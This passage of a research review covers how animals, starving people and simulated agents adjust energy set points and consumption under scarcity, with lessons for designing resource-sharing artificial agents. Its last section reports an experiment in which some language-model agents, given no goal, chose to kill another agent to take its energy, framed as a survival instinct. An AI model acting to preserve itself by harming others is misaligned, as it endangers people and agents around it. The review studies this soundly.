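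Yet these hamsters had enough food. They usually left part of their daily portion, and both groups gained more than 20 per cent in weight over the winter. But they lacked a reserve. Some other animals respond to the same lack of security by fattening up, so a designer can't assume that an uncertain supply will make an agent frugal. The hamsters also economized when they did not need to, which would be a false alarm in an artificial agent.

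### What torpor costs

The hamsters with full stores would have had no reason to avoid torpor if it had no drawbacks. Siutz and Millesi list suspected harms: weaker immunity, damage from reactive forms of oxygen, poorer connections between nerve cells, and poorer memory. A torpid animal is also immobile and unresponsive, so it can't look for food or run from a predator.

The danger of torpor depends on where the animal hides. Siutz and Millesi cite studies in which hibernators survived better in winter than in their active season, probably because few predators can reach them in their burrows. A mouse that goes torpid in the open lacks that protection.

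Rewarming also has drawbacks. The animal has to burn scarce fuel to heat its whole body, and its demand for oxygen peaks as it does so. In arctic ground squirrels, blood oxygen drops below normal only at this stage. Rewarming can also stress cells that have been cold. The sooner an animal wakes, the less energy it has saved to make up for these drawbacks.

### People on half rations

Humans use less energy at rest when food runs short, though they do not enter torpor. In the Minnesota starvation experiment, reported in *Experimental Starvation in Man*, Keys, Brozek and colleagues (1945) cut the food of 34 healthy young male volunteers by 44 per cent for six months, from an average of 3,150 Calories a day to 1,755. The men lost 24 per cent of their weight, and their oxygen use at rest fell by 38.7 per cent. *Modeling transitions in body composition* (Hargrove, Heinz and Heinz, 2008) uses the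 fuller data that Keys published in 1950, which give a larger cut of 55 per cent, from 3,492 Calories a day to an average of about 1,570.

By the end, the men's weight had nearly stopped falling. *The range of adaptation*, a review of such studies, calls this the most effective demonstration of human adaptation on record, because the men had reached a steady state on about half their usual food. Their weight steadied partly because Keys wanted it to level off at 24 weeks and adjusted each man's bread and potatoes every week to keep it on course. The men were also retaining water, which hid some of the tissue they were losing. Even so, they were living on far less energy than before.

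The men saved energy largely by losing body mass. Westerterp (2013), in *Physical activity and physical activity induced energy expenditure in humans*, attributes 58 per cent of the saving to physical activity, 32 per cent to resting metabolism and 10 per cent to digestion. He also separates what the men saved by being smaller from what they saved through changes in how their bodies worked. Multiplied together, his figures show that about 44 per cent of the total saving came from having a lighter body to move and less tissue to feed, 35 per cent from moving less, and only about 11 per cent from tissue using less energy than before.

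*The range of adaptation* does not count the effect of lost tissue as true adaptation, and it cites the physiologist Francisco Grande's view that the word normally covers only changes that leave the body's functions unimpaired. Much of what happened in Minnesota does not meet that definition. The men could run on a treadmill for 245 seconds before the experiment and 52 seconds after it, and their strength fell by about 30 per cent. Their scores on tests of intellect held up, but they lost the will to use their minds. Keys and colleagues thought the physical apathy could be "a protective adaptation to conserve calories", and it surely saved some calories.

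The men's appetite did not adapt. Their hunger grew throughout the six months, and food became one of their favourite topics. They were always cold and wore heavy clothes in July, although their body temperature had dropped only slightly. People who are cool and seeking warmth are below their set point, by the same test that separates a fever from overheating. Smith (2023), in *Similarities and differences regarding acute anorexia nervosa and semi-starvation*, calls the men's state "shallow torpor", in which falling leptin signals a shortage to the brain and the body saves heat by keeping still. She also points out that the feeling of cold comes from the skin and not the core, so it is weak evidence about the set point for core temperature. The hunger is harder to discount, because it grew even though the men were using much less energy.

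That combination made them irritable and hard to live with. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* adds that they had violent impulses, went on spending sprees and sometimes took dangerous risks, all of which stopped once they were eating properly again. An agent that cuts its consumption without lowering its set point may be just as troublesome to those around it.

### Four features to copy

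A designer could copy four features of how these animals lower their needs. The change has a trigger, it stops at a lower limit, it can be reversed, and it actually reduces consumption. Suppose the warehouse robot, which uses 10 points of charge an hour at work, also has a low-power mode that uses 2 points an hour.

The mouse's trigger compares energy intake with energy use. The robot could likewise track how much charge it has gained and used over the past day, and slow down when it keeps using more than it gains. This balance is a better signal than the lack of a full reserve, which sent well-fed hamsters into torpor. The robot should also respond only to the resource that is scarce, as the mice's temperature responded to calories and not to protein.

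A torpid mouse lets its temperature drift until it nears the minimum, and then starts heating again. The robot should likewise respond weakly to a deficit while its battery is above a minimum charge, and at full strength once the battery reaches that minimum. If its gain is low everywhere, it responds weakly even to a dangerous deficit, and its battery can run out.

Returning to normal operation uses energy, so the robot's minimum charge has to be high enough to cover it. If restarting takes 20 points, a robot that lets its battery fall to 10 cannot wake itself. The energy needed to restart also determines when the low-power mode is worth using. The mode saves 8 points an hour, so it takes two and a half hours to save the 20 points used in restarting. A robot that slows down for every brief dip in supply will use more charge than if it had kept working.

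The designer has to build in lower consumption separately, because lowering the battery target saves charge only once, while the low-power mode saves it for as long as it lasts. The four agents that need 40 units and get 28 would have to cut their use by 30 per cent. A mouse can make a larger cut for a few hours by letting its body cool and staying still. The men in Minnesota managed it for six months, but partly by using up their own muscle.

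## When does scarcity raise the set point instead?

An animal that cannot count on its next meal may want to store more energy, even while it uses less. Biologists call this the insurance hypothesis because it treats body fat as insurance against running out of food. On this hypothesis, an animal should carry more fat when its food is less reliable. *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* (Bateson and Pepper, 2023) describes this as a rise in the set point, the level around which the animal regulates its weight. A designer who copies animals may therefore get agents whose set points rise when resources are scarce.

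### The price of insurance

Extra fat makes an animal less likely to starve, but a heavier animal needs more energy, moves less easily and runs a higher risk of injury. Behavioural ecologists have modelled this trade-off mathematically since the 1980s. *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans* (Nettle, Andrews and Bateson, 2016) gives a simple version, in which an animal uses 1 unit of energy in each period. With 2 or more units in reserve it never starves, with 1 unit it starves half the time, and with none it always does. Each extra unit of weight raises its risk of dying from other causes, such as predators, by 1 per cent. When it finds food, it can eat up to 10 units.

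The best policy is to start eating only when the reserve falls to a threshold, which depends on how often the animal finds food. The threshold is 2 units if the animal always finds food, 4 if it finds food in 80 per cent of periods, and 7 if it finds food in 40 per cent.

An animal with 4 units is down to 1 after three empty periods in a row. The chance of three in a row is under 1 per cent (0.2³) when food turns up 80 per cent of the time, but 22 per cent (0.6³) when it turns up 40 per cent of the time. With 7 units the animal can safely survive five empty periods, and the chance of six in a row is about 5 per cent at the lower rate. Starvation is so much worse than a little extra weight that the larger reserve is worth carrying.

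The result depends on how harmful it is to store reserves. When Nettle and colleagues made each extra unit of weight more dangerous, the best reserve became smaller and changed less with the food supply. For an artificial agent, storage may do very little harm. A battery has a fixed capacity, but money and computing credits can be kept with almost no drawback, so by this logic an agent that holds them should respond strongly to uncertainty.

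An animal may also have a target reserve that it cannot reach. When Nettle and colleagues limited how much their animal could eat at once, its target rose under unreliable supply, but its reserve often stayed well below the target. This may explain why starlings lost weight when researchers unpredictably cut their feeding time by 40 per cent, but gained weight in another experiment with a cut of 29 per cent. This combination is especially bad for a group of agents, because each has a higher set point and less chance of reaching it.

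### Heavier birds that ate less

Bateson, Andrews and colleagues (2021), in *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption*, ran four experiments on 12 starlings. In three of them, six males had free access to food for a week, and then each day a machine withdrew the food for 12 randomly chosen 20-minute periods. In the fourth, six females pecked a key for ten seconds of access to food. Every peck worked at first, then only 40 per cent did, and then 20 per cent.

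The birds ate about 13 per cent less when food was unreliable, yet their weight at dusk rose by about 3 per cent. Dusk weight includes food still in the gut. Dawn weight is a better guide to fat, and its rise was too small to be statistically significant. The evidence is stronger that the birds kept their weight up on less food. The weight they maintained per gram of food rose by about 18 per cent and stayed above its original level for a week or two after the birds could feed freely again.

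Bateson and colleagues don't know exactly how the birds managed this. Their droppings contained about 1 per cent less energy per gram, so the birds may have absorbed slightly more energy from their food, but not enough to make up for eating 13 per cent less. They rested more in one experiment but not consistently in the others. They probably also lowered their metabolic rate, but nobody measured it.

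Bateson and Pepper describe a longer experiment that suggests where some of the savings came from. For 19 weeks, researchers removed starlings' food for a random five-hour period on five days a week. By the last week, these birds were about 2.7 per cent heavier than birds with constant access, although they had eaten slightly less. They also regrew feathers more slowly, and the protective caps on their chromosomes shortened faster, which is a sign of ageing. The birds seem to have built up reserves by cutting back on maintaining their bodies.

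Low-ranking birds provide better evidence that the target weight itself moves and that their weight doesn't merely drift. Other birds often push them away from food, yet in willow tits and starlings they carry more fat than dominant birds. When researchers removed the dominant birds, the low-ranking ones lost weight. If access to food had been limiting their weight, they should have gained. They behaved as if the extra fat had been protection against food shortage that they no longer needed.

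The response is not universal. Zebra finches do not gain weight when food is unpredictable, and even in starlings the gains are small.

### Spending less while wanting more

An animal can respond to scarcity with torpor and fattening at the same time, as the starlings apparently did, because the two change different quantities. Torpor lowers the animal's consumption rate, while fattening as insurance raises its desired reserve, the set point for stored energy.

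Suppose a bird normally eats and uses 20 units of energy a day. Food becomes unreliable, and it now gets 17.4 units, or 13 per cent less. If it cuts its use to 17 units, it stores 0.4 units a day despite eating less.

The warehouse robot could do the same if its charger became unreliable. It could switch to its low-power mode, which saves 8 points of charge an hour, and raise its battery set point from 80 to 95 per cent. Filling the larger reserve takes 15 extra points once, which the low-power mode would save in less than two hours.

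So a designer has to specify both responses. The rule "adapt to scarcity as animals do" alone could make an agent use less, store more, or both. The effect on other agents depends on which it does and on when it fills the store.

### Do people do it too?

Food insecurity, meaning limited or uncertain access to adequate food, is associated with higher body weight, mainly among women in rich countries. Nettle and colleagues combined 125 studies and found that food-insecure people had 21 per cent higher odds of high body weight overall. Correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished shrank this estimate by about a third on a logarithmic scale. Among women in rich countries, the odds were about 50 per cent higher for those who were food insecure. The association was absent in men and averaged close to zero in poorer countries.

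Nettle and colleagues suggest that extra weight may have been a greater disadvantage for men in the evolutionary past, but they call this explanation tentative. In poorer countries, people may be unable to get enough energy-rich food to build the reserve they want. In Trinidad and Tobago, food-insecure people were no heavier than others but were more likely to say they were trying to gain weight. The pattern may also be less consistent than it appeared in 2016. *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity*, from an upper-middle-income country, links severe food insecurity to obesity and reports no significant difference between the sexes.

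Researchers disagree about how the weight gain happens. In surveys, food-insecure women in rich countries generally report eating no more Calories than other women, and sometimes fewer. But when American adults spent three days in a residential facility with free vending machines, the food-insecure ones ate about 700 more Calories a day than the others. People under-report what they eat, so the surveys may be wrong. Or both findings may be right, if food-insecure people want more food than they can usually get.

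There is some evidence that people, like the starlings, can save energy. In experiments that Bateson and Pepper review, women ate either six meals a day or an irregular number between three and nine, with the same total energy over two weeks. On the irregular schedule, their bodies used less energy to process food. Their weight did not increase significantly in that time. The women knew the schedule in advance, so the experiments tested irregularity rather than uncertainty.

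Cheap food is a rival explanation. *Food Insecurity and Adolescent Obesity in the United States* found that moderate food insecurity was associated with 48 per cent higher odds of obesity, while severe food insecurity showed no significant association. The study attributes this mainly to poor diet. The insurance hypothesis could explain the same result, since people who are severely short of food may be unable to store any. *From pantry to physiology* adds two other possible causes of weight gain, overeating after periods of hunger and the effects of stress hormones. Any of these could be how the body reaches a higher set point, or could raise weight without changing the set point. No experiment has imposed the full experience of food insecurity on people, so the human evidence isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart, and the case for a rising set point rests mostly on animal evidence.

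### When every agent wants a reserve

Suppose the four agents that used to need 40 units a day have cut their use to the 28 units available. Then deliveries become unreliable, and each agent decides to keep two days' supply in reserve, so together they want 56 extra units. If they cut their use by another 10 per cent, they save 2.8 units a day, and filling the reserves takes 20 days. Until then, every agent has a deficit again and a reason to take from the others.

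Hoarding could also lead to more hoarding. In the 2021 experiments, dawn weight rose more where three birds shared each feeder than where two did. If artificial agents respond to competition in the same way, one agent's hoarding will make supply less reliable for the rest, and they will then raise their set points too.

An agent that learns from experience may go on hoarding after a shortage ends. *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain* (Higginson and McNamara, 2016) models an animal that can see whether food is plentiful now but has to infer whether it lives in a good or a bad world. In the good world, plenty lasts 50 time steps on average and shortages last 10. In the bad world, both last 20. After repeated shortages, the animal concludes that the world is probably bad, so when food returns it builds a larger reserve than it would have if food had always been plentiful.

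The model was designed to explain why people regain weight after dieting, and it includes only one animal, with no competitors. Applying it to groups of artificial agents is therefore an inference. But its logic applies to any agent, with or without a body, that has a store, a penalty for running out and some uncertainty about future supply.

Some hoarding is harmless. When the animal in this model has a comfortable reserve, it searches harder if food is plentiful than if it is scarce. If the surplus would otherwise go to waste, agents that store it will need less from the common supply in the next shortage. Hoarding does harm when agents fill their reserves from a supply that is already short. A designer could let reserves grow only while supply exceeds what all the agents are using, but the agents would then need trustworthy information about each other's use.

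### An hour's warning

If uncertainty makes agents hoard, reliable forecasts might make them hoard less. This is difficult to test in animals because irregular food is usually also unpredictable. Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025), in *Ability to predict irregular periods of food deprivation improves body-weight regulation*, separated irregularity from unpredictability. They kept 16 starlings in individual cages for 32 days and, on half the days, removed each bird's food for five hours, starting at an unpredictable time. For eight birds, the inside of the food bowl was green for an hour before every interruption. The other eight saw a green bowl just as often, but it didn't predict when their food would disappear.

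The warned birds ate less during the hour, although the researchers had expected them to fill up. This response grew stronger as the experiment went on. Yet these birds lost less weight while the food was gone and regained less afterwards. Parker and colleagues infer that the birds had learned to lower their energy use in advance, but the researchers did not measure energy use. The birds also spent less of the warning hour perching still, so any saving in that hour did not come from inactivity.

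The evidence that warnings reduce the desired reserve is weaker. The birds gained an average of 1.43 grams, or nearly 2 per cent, and the rate of gain did not differ detectably between the warned and unwarned groups (p = 0.519). The unwarned birds were heavier overall, but that result comes from an exploratory analysis that adjusted for how recently each bird had gone without food. Earlier experiments found no benefit from predictability, although their birds may never have learned the schedule.

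For artificial agents, the experiment gives fair support to the idea that a forecast helps an agent save early and avoid large swings in its reserve, but only tentative support to the idea that a forecast lowers the set point for that reserve. An hour's notice of one interruption also differs from confidence in next month's supply. Higginson and McNamara's model is more relevant to long-term confidence. In it, after a long run of plenty, the animal comes to believe that conditions are good and lets its reserve shrink. A credible guarantee of future supply might have the same effect sooner.

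Each starling also had its own food bowl, so no bird could respond to the warning by taking another's food. Agents that share a supply could all rush to stock up as soon as a shortage was forecast. Some animals, including rats and some finches, do eat more before an expected fast. Parker and colleagues suggest that starlings may not do this, because flying animals have small guts, which limit how much they can eat in advance. An artificial agent with plenty of storage has no such limit, so its designer would need to cap how much it can take between the forecast and the shortage.

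## How could an artificial agent lower its set point, and what have simulations found?

A designer can prepare an agent for shortages by letting it lower its set point, its gain or its consumption rate. Each change makes the agent take less for a while. But an agent has to replace what it uses, so in the long run only a lower consumption rate reduces what it takes.

### Wanting less without using less

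Suppose the warehouse robot spends one minute of every hour at the charger for each point its battery is below the set point, and the charger supplies half a point a minute. The robot uses 10 points an hour, so it needs 20 minutes of charging an hour to replace them. It charges for that long only when its battery is 20 points below the set point, so with a set point of 80 the battery settles at 60.

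| What the designer lowers | Set point | Gain (minutes of charging per point short) | Use per hour | Battery settles at | Charging per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 1 | 10 | 60 | 20 minutes |
| Set point | 60 | 1 | 10 | 40 | 20 minutes |
| Gain | 80 | 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 20 minutes |
| Consumption rate | 80 | 1 | 2 | 76 | 4 minutes |

After the set point drops to 60, the battery runs down by 20 points, which frees 40 minutes of charging time for other robots. The robot then goes back to charging for 20 minutes an hour. Halving the gain has the same effect. Mice in torpor saved a lot of energy by lowering their gain because it controlled how much heat they made, and making heat was what used their energy. But the robot's gain controls only how strongly it acts to recharge its battery.

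A lower set point does reduce demand in some cases. An agent that uses a fixed share of its store each day will use less if it stores less. Demand also falls if the set point is for daily intake, as it is for the four agents that share 28 units, but the designer still has to make sure that such an agent can work on the smaller intake.

### Signal, speed, floor and return

The designer also has to choose which signal the agent uses to detect a fall in supply. The agent's own deficit is the easiest to measure, but a broken charging plug can cause the same deficit as a blackout. The amount of the resource the agent can see is more informative if it can see enough of the world. A published figure for the whole supply would be better still, but someone has to measure it and the agents have to trust it.

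The right speed of adjustment depends on how many agents are adjusting. The four agents together want 40 units a day but get 28. If each lowers its set point by a quarter of the 12-unit gap, the gap closes in one day. If each lowers it by a tenth of the gap, 7.2 units are still missing after one day and 4.3 after two. If each lowers it by half the gap, they give up 24 units between them, twice what was needed. The next day they have a surplus of 12 and raise their set points again, and the group keeps swinging between shortage and surplus. (This ignores the fact that the smallest agent has only 4 units to give up.) An agent on its own could safely close half the gap each day, or all of it, so a test on a single agent would not reveal the problem.

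The floor limits how far the set point can fall, but the agent's actual level can still drop below it. A robot whose set point never goes below 50 can run out of charge if it finds no charger, so the floor has to be high enough for the agent to start looking in time.

Finally, the designer has to decide how the set point returns to normal. It could rise as the signal that lowered it reverses, rise at a fixed rate, or stay low until a person approves the change. If it returns too slowly, the agents go without unnecessarily, but if it returns too fast, they all rush to refill when the supply has barely recovered.

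### Khan's six animals

Khan made all these choices for his simulated animals and had six animals share a food supply. They lived on a square grid 99 units wide and died if their energy reached 0. A static world always had four food items. In a seasonal world, the number of items fell from four to one and rose again, changing by one every 2,000 time steps. In an extreme world, the number jumped between four and one every 2,000 steps.

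Khan compared three kinds of animal. Homeostatic animals had a fixed energy set point of 0.7, allostatic animals could change theirs, and social allostatic animals could also become more tolerant of stress after friendly contact. Each run had six animals of the same kind and lasted 30,000 steps. He ran each kind 24 times in each world.

The signal for scarcity is a number called C, which ranges from 0 to 1 and loosely imitates the stress hormone cortisol. At each step,

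change in C = 0.005 × (mean error − mean resource).

The mean error is the average distance of the animal's two needs, energy and social contact, from their set points. The mean resource is the average of the food in view and the value of the best companion in view. C therefore rises when the animal's needs exceed the resources in view.

The energy set point then changes according to

change in set point = −2 × (change in C) + 0.001 × (0.7 − set point).

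The first term lowers the set point when C rises and raises it when C falls. The second term slowly pulls the set point back towards 0.7. Khan also keeps the set point between 0.5 and 1.0.

The animals see 20 units ahead, in a cone that extends 10 degrees to each side. This covers about 70 square units, or 0.7 per cent of the grid, so an animal will often see no food even when all four items are there. C can therefore rise because of bad luck in searching as well as real scarcity.

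### The rule over one shortage

To see what the rule does, suppose that food is scarce for 2,000 steps. C starts at 0, the mean error stays at 0.3 and the mean resource stays at 0.1. C then rises by 0.001 a step, and after *t* steps the set point is

0.7 − 2 × (1 − e^(−0.001*t*)),

until it reaches the floor. At step 2,000 food becomes plentiful, and the two numbers swap, so that the mean error is 0.1 and the mean resource is 0.3.

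| Step | Food | C | Set point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | scarce | 0 | 0.70 |
| 50 | scarce | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 105 | scarce | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | scarce | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,500 | scarce | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 2,000 | scarce | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 2,036 | plentiful | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 2,200 | plentiful | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | plentiful | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4,000 | plentiful | 0 | 0.81 |

The set point reaches its floor after about 105 steps and stays there until C reaches its ceiling at step 1,000. C can't rise any further, so the first term drops out (assuming C's rate of change then counts as zero) and the second term raises the set point again. Because the set point follows the change in C and not its level, it climbs to 0.63 by step 2,000 even though food is still just as scarce.

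When food returns, the set point rises well past its starting value. Most of the increase in C during the shortage had no effect because the set point was already at its floor. But as C falls, the set point can rise until it reaches its maximum of 1.0, which happens about 200 steps after the shortage ends. Its average over the 4,000 steps is about 0.73, slightly above the fixed set point it was meant to improve on.

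The timing would differ in a real run because the animal's error would change. The error shrinks as the set point falls, which slows the rise in C, but it grows as the animal runs out of energy. If energy stayed constant during the shortage, the set point would take about 150 steps to reach the floor, and C would not reach its ceiling until about step 1,900. In that case, the set point would hardly recover before food returned, and it would still overshoot 0.7 afterwards, though by less.

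A designer could avoid both problems by tying the set point to the level of C, for example with

set point = 0.7 − 0.2 × C.

The set point would then stay at 0.5 for as long as C stayed at 1, and it would never exceed 0.7. However, it would take 1,000 steps to reach the floor instead of 105. Khan's rule responds quickly because it reacts to the first small rise in C.

### Longer lives

Allostatic animals lived 13 per cent longer on average than homeostatic ones, and social allostatic animals lived 29 per cent longer. The differences were larger in the more changeable worlds, and in the static world homeostatic and allostatic animals did about equally well. The plausible range for the 13 per cent figure is 0.3 to 26 per cent, so the benefit of a moving set point alone is only just distinguishable from zero.

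More than half of the total gain depended on the social signals. After friendly contact, a second signal called O, which imitates the hormone oxytocin, rises in both animals. O raises the level of C at which an animal becomes stressed from 0.5 to as much as 1, and it makes differences in rank seem smaller.

An earlier model suggests that social signals can help simulated animals tolerate scarcity without lowering their set points. In 2022, Khan and Cañamero, in *The Long-Term Efficacy of “Social Buffering” in Artificial Social Agents*, fixed the set points for energy and social contact at 1, the maximum. Some of the animals had social bonds, and contact between bonded animals made them value each other more as partners. When contact could also change how much stress these animals tolerated, they lived 20 to 75 per cent longer, depending on the world and on which animals had bonds.

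Khan also measured how close the animals stayed to their set points. Social allostatic animals stayed significantly closer than homeostatic ones, but allostatic animals without the social signals did not. Judging from the published statistics, this comparison appears to have used only 27 data points, while the comparison of lifespans used 216.

The measure is also a poor guide to how well the animals did, because an animal can get closer to its set point by moving the set point. An animal with an energy of 0.5 is 0.2 below a set point of 0.7 and exactly at a set point of 0.5, but it is equally near starvation in both cases. Lifespan is a better measure because every animal dies at the same energy level.

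### Did the animals want less?

Khan's results do not show whether the animals lowered their set points during a food shortage or raised them after it, because he reports the set points' entropy but not their average in good and bad times. Entropy is high when a quantity takes many different values and low when it takes few. For allostatic animals it was 3.64 bits in the static world and 2.83 in the extreme world, where it fell sharply after the first 5,000 steps. Khan infers that the animals had found stable settings that suited their surroundings. But entropy would be low whether the set points were stuck at 0.5 or at 1.0.

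One of Khan's other results conflicts with his equations. In the equation for the stress threshold, O can only raise the threshold above 0.5, yet he reports an average of 0.45 in the extreme world. Counting dead animals as zero could produce that average, but he does not explain it.

It is also unclear why a lower set point would lengthen an animal's life. The food it saves cannot fully explain this. In Khan and Cañamero's model, an unstressed animal used 0.003 units of energy per step. At that rate, lowering the set point by 0.2 saves enough energy for 67 steps, but the shortages in Khan's extreme world lasted 2,000 steps. A lower set point also doesn't make meals less frequent once the animal's energy store has run down. A meal in Khan's model adds 0.25 units, which would last 83 steps at the same rate of use, whatever the set point.

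A lower set point might help by changing the animal's priorities. The animal in the earlier example kept looking for food and ignored a companion because its hunger had a strength of 0.5 and its loneliness only 0.4. If its energy set point falls by 0.2, its hunger falls to 0.3 and it turns to the companion. This is close to the triage that Pihlakas wanted for objectives that an agent cannot meet.

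Another possibility is that the animals used less energy because they were less stressed. In Khan and Cañamero's model, stress makes an animal move faster, and moving faster uses more energy:

speed = 0.5 × (1 + C)

energy used per step = 0.003 × 2 × speed.

An animal with C at 1 therefore uses 0.006 units of energy a step, twice as much as an animal with C at 0. Khan kept the link between C and speed but did not publish a rule for energy loss. If he kept the earlier rule, a lower set point would reduce the animal's error, which would slow the rise of C and so reduce energy use. Even then, a shortage long enough to raise C to its maximum would leave the animal wanting less food but using more energy. The starlings, by contrast, used less energy while building up their reserves.

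The animals might also have lived longer because their set points rose after each shortage, which would have made them build up larger reserves before the next one. Khan could test this by adding animals whose set point can fall but never rise above 0.7, and others with a fixed set point higher than 0.7. If the animals with the high fixed set point lived as long as those with adjustable set points, lowering the set point in a shortage would not explain the longer lives.

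### Fighting and other gaps

In Khan's model, an animal whose C reaches the stress threshold may attack lower-ranked animals instead of grooming them. The printed formula for the chance of an attack is 4 × (1 − the partner's value), so an attack is certain if the value is 0.75 or less. In the worked example, C passes the normal threshold of 0.5 at step 500. By then the set point has been at its floor for almost 400 steps, so the animal wants less food but is more dangerous to its neighbours. An attack also raises the victim's C, which lowers the victim's set point, and an attacker could exploit this.

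Khan doesn't report how often the animals fought, so his results cannot show whether adapting agents are more peaceful. Khan and Cañamero did record aggression, at rates of 6 to 9 per cent in the static world, 10 to 14 per cent in the seasonal world and 14 to 18 per cent in the extreme world. But their animals had fixed set points for food and company, so these figures show only that the animals fought more in harder worlds.

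We also don't know whether Khan's model produced enough food for all its animals, because Khan doesn't give enough detail to calculate it. In Khan and Cañamero's model, each food item regrew by at most 0.001 units a step, so four items produced at most 0.004, while six unstressed animals used 0.018. Unless several animals could feed on one item at once and each gain the full amount, food was running out even in the static world. Lowering a set point may help an animal survive until it finds food, but it cannot make up for a permanent lack of food for the group.

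Three other features of his simulations limit what the results show about groups of artificial agents. First, adapting has no downside for the simulated animals, which Khan calls a critical limitation. Real mice must burn fuel to rewarm after torpor, and people on half rations lose strength. Second, Khan averaged his results over all six animals, so low-ranking animals may have given up food while high-ranking ones lived longer. Third, no run mixed adapting animals with non-adapting ones, so the simulations did not test how adapting animals fare beside neighbours that don't cut back.

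### An agent that survived by wanting more

A model from the year before makes it more plausible that the benefit came from stocking up. In *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework*, Khan and Lowe (2024) simulated a single agent with no body and no rivals. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent has a model of the world and chooses actions it expects to bring the sensations it prefers. This agent preferred not to feel hungry or lonely.

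Khan and Lowe tested four versions of their agent, running each ten times for 300 steps. The agent's energy fell by 0.03 units a step, and a meal restored 0.4. Food appeared at random in one step out of five, but the agent could also explore, which guaranteed it would see food at the next step. Its simulated cortisol rose when its observations became more surprising or when it could not decide what to do.

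| Version | Share of the run the agent survived | Average energy set point |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set point | 41% | 0.70 |
| Fixed set point, with learning | 68% | 0.70 |
| Cortisol changes the set point | 89% | 0.81 |
| Cortisol changes the set point and the rate of learning | 96% | 0.76 |

The moving set point more than doubled the agent's survival and helped it more than learning did. But the set point rose, and Khan and Lowe explain that the higher target made the agent eat more, which kept its energy high in an uncertain world. A reserve of 0.7 lasts about 23 steps without food, and one of 0.81 lasts 27.

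The agent also held more energy with the moving set point. Its energy averaged 82 per cent of a target of 0.81, or about 0.66, compared with 69 per cent of a target of 0.7, or about 0.48, with the fixed set point. The higher target and larger reserve resemble a bird putting on fat more than a mouse entering torpor.

Their printed equation makes the rise surprising:

new set point = old set point ÷ (1 + change in cortisol).

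Under the printed equation, a 0.1 rise in cortisol lowers a set point of 0.7 to 0.64. But Khan and Lowe report that the set point rose early on, when cortisol was high, and fell as cortisol subsided. The simplest explanation is that the equation is printed with the wrong sign.

Another explanation is that fluctuations in cortisol raise the set point. If cortisol rises by 0.1 and then falls by 0.1, the equation takes the set point from 0.7 to 0.636 and then to 0.707, slightly above where it started. About 15 such swings would raise it to 0.81. Khan and Lowe do not discuss this possibility, but it shows how a rule that seems to lower the set point under stress can raise it over time. A designer should therefore test a rule on signals that repeatedly rise and fall, as well as on a single shortage.

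A lone agent can raise its set point without taking food from anyone. If the four agents that share 28 units did the same, each would have a larger deficit and more reason to take from the others. Better survival in a single-agent test is therefore weak evidence that a rule will help a group. This model also does not independently confirm Khan's later results, because he worked on both.

### Other uses of allostasis in AI

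Many computer models of allostasis keep set points fixed. *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration* gives several examples. In 2010, Sanchez-Fibla and colleagues described a robot that imitated how a rodent explores an open arena by balancing a need for security against a need for arousal. In other models, learning or competition between needs determines what the agent does next. The simulated animal that moved between warmth and water also had fixed set points. As the warm area shrank, it still attended to both needs evenly but stayed further from both set points. Better ranking of its needs kept it from neglecting either one but could not make up for the lost warm area.

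The same paper mentions a proposal for a recycling plant whose robots would use homeostatic and allostatic principles, individually and across the whole plant. This proposal is closer to the problem of shared resources, because a plant's owner can set priorities for all its machines.

Henry (2025) uses allostasis for a different purpose, to decide how often an AI system may repeat an action. Henry starts from the same idea as Koob and Le Moal's model of addiction, that a person who repeats something pleasant too often lowers their set point for mood. Henry suggests simulating this process to find when further repetition does more harm than good. An AI that makes paperclips for an office worker who needs five would stop at about five and make more when demand recovered.

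In this scheme, which Henry calls hormetic alignment, the agent would look up its limits in a database and ask people for values when it meets an unfamiliar kind of action. These limits could stop an agent from overproducing. But they depend on how often the agent has acted and how useful another repetition would be, so they would not determine how four agents should divide 28 units.

In his doctoral thesis, *Modeling Affect-Based Relationships and Social Allostasis as Mechanisms for Adaptation* (2020), Khan tried to change consumption more directly. In the last experiment, simulated animals with social support used less energy when they were stressed. He reports small improvements in viability, which helped the animals survive an additional phase of the simulation, but also the emergence of "stress eating". This mechanism is closer to torpor than his later set-point rule because it reduces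 how much energy an animal uses. But it depends on having companions, and an agent that copies it would need some real work it could stop doing.

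## How do AI agents without adjustable set points behave when resources run short?

Khan and Cañamero's simulated animals, which had fixed set points for food and company, fought more in harder worlds. Few other researchers have counted fights among homeostatic agents, so most of the evidence on how AI agents behave in a shortage comes from language models. In these experiments, a program describes the situation to a language model, the model replies with an action, and the program carries it out. Such an agent has no set point unless someone gives it one, and none of the experiments below let an agent lower a set point. The experiments can therefore suggest how much conflict there is to prevent, but not whether adjusting set points would prevent it.

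### Two agents and no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put two agents side by side on a grid with no food. Each agent started with 20 units of energy. Moving used 2 units a step, staying still used 1, and an agent that ran out died. They told the agents these rules and said that an agent could share its energy, or kill another agent and take its energy, but they gave the agents no goal. In some trials, they also told each agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

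| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" wording | Shared | Shared, "game" wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

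Masumori and Ikegami do not state how many trials they ran, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages and standard deviations for the number of gifts also fit six trials per model and wording. GPT-4o therefore probably attacked in five of six trials by default and in one of six with the "game" wording. That difference is only suggestive (p = 0.08 on a standard statistical test). The attack rates of zero are also weak evidence, since a model that attacks a third of the time would have a 9 per cent chance of not attacking in six trials. Newer models have replaced all eight, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

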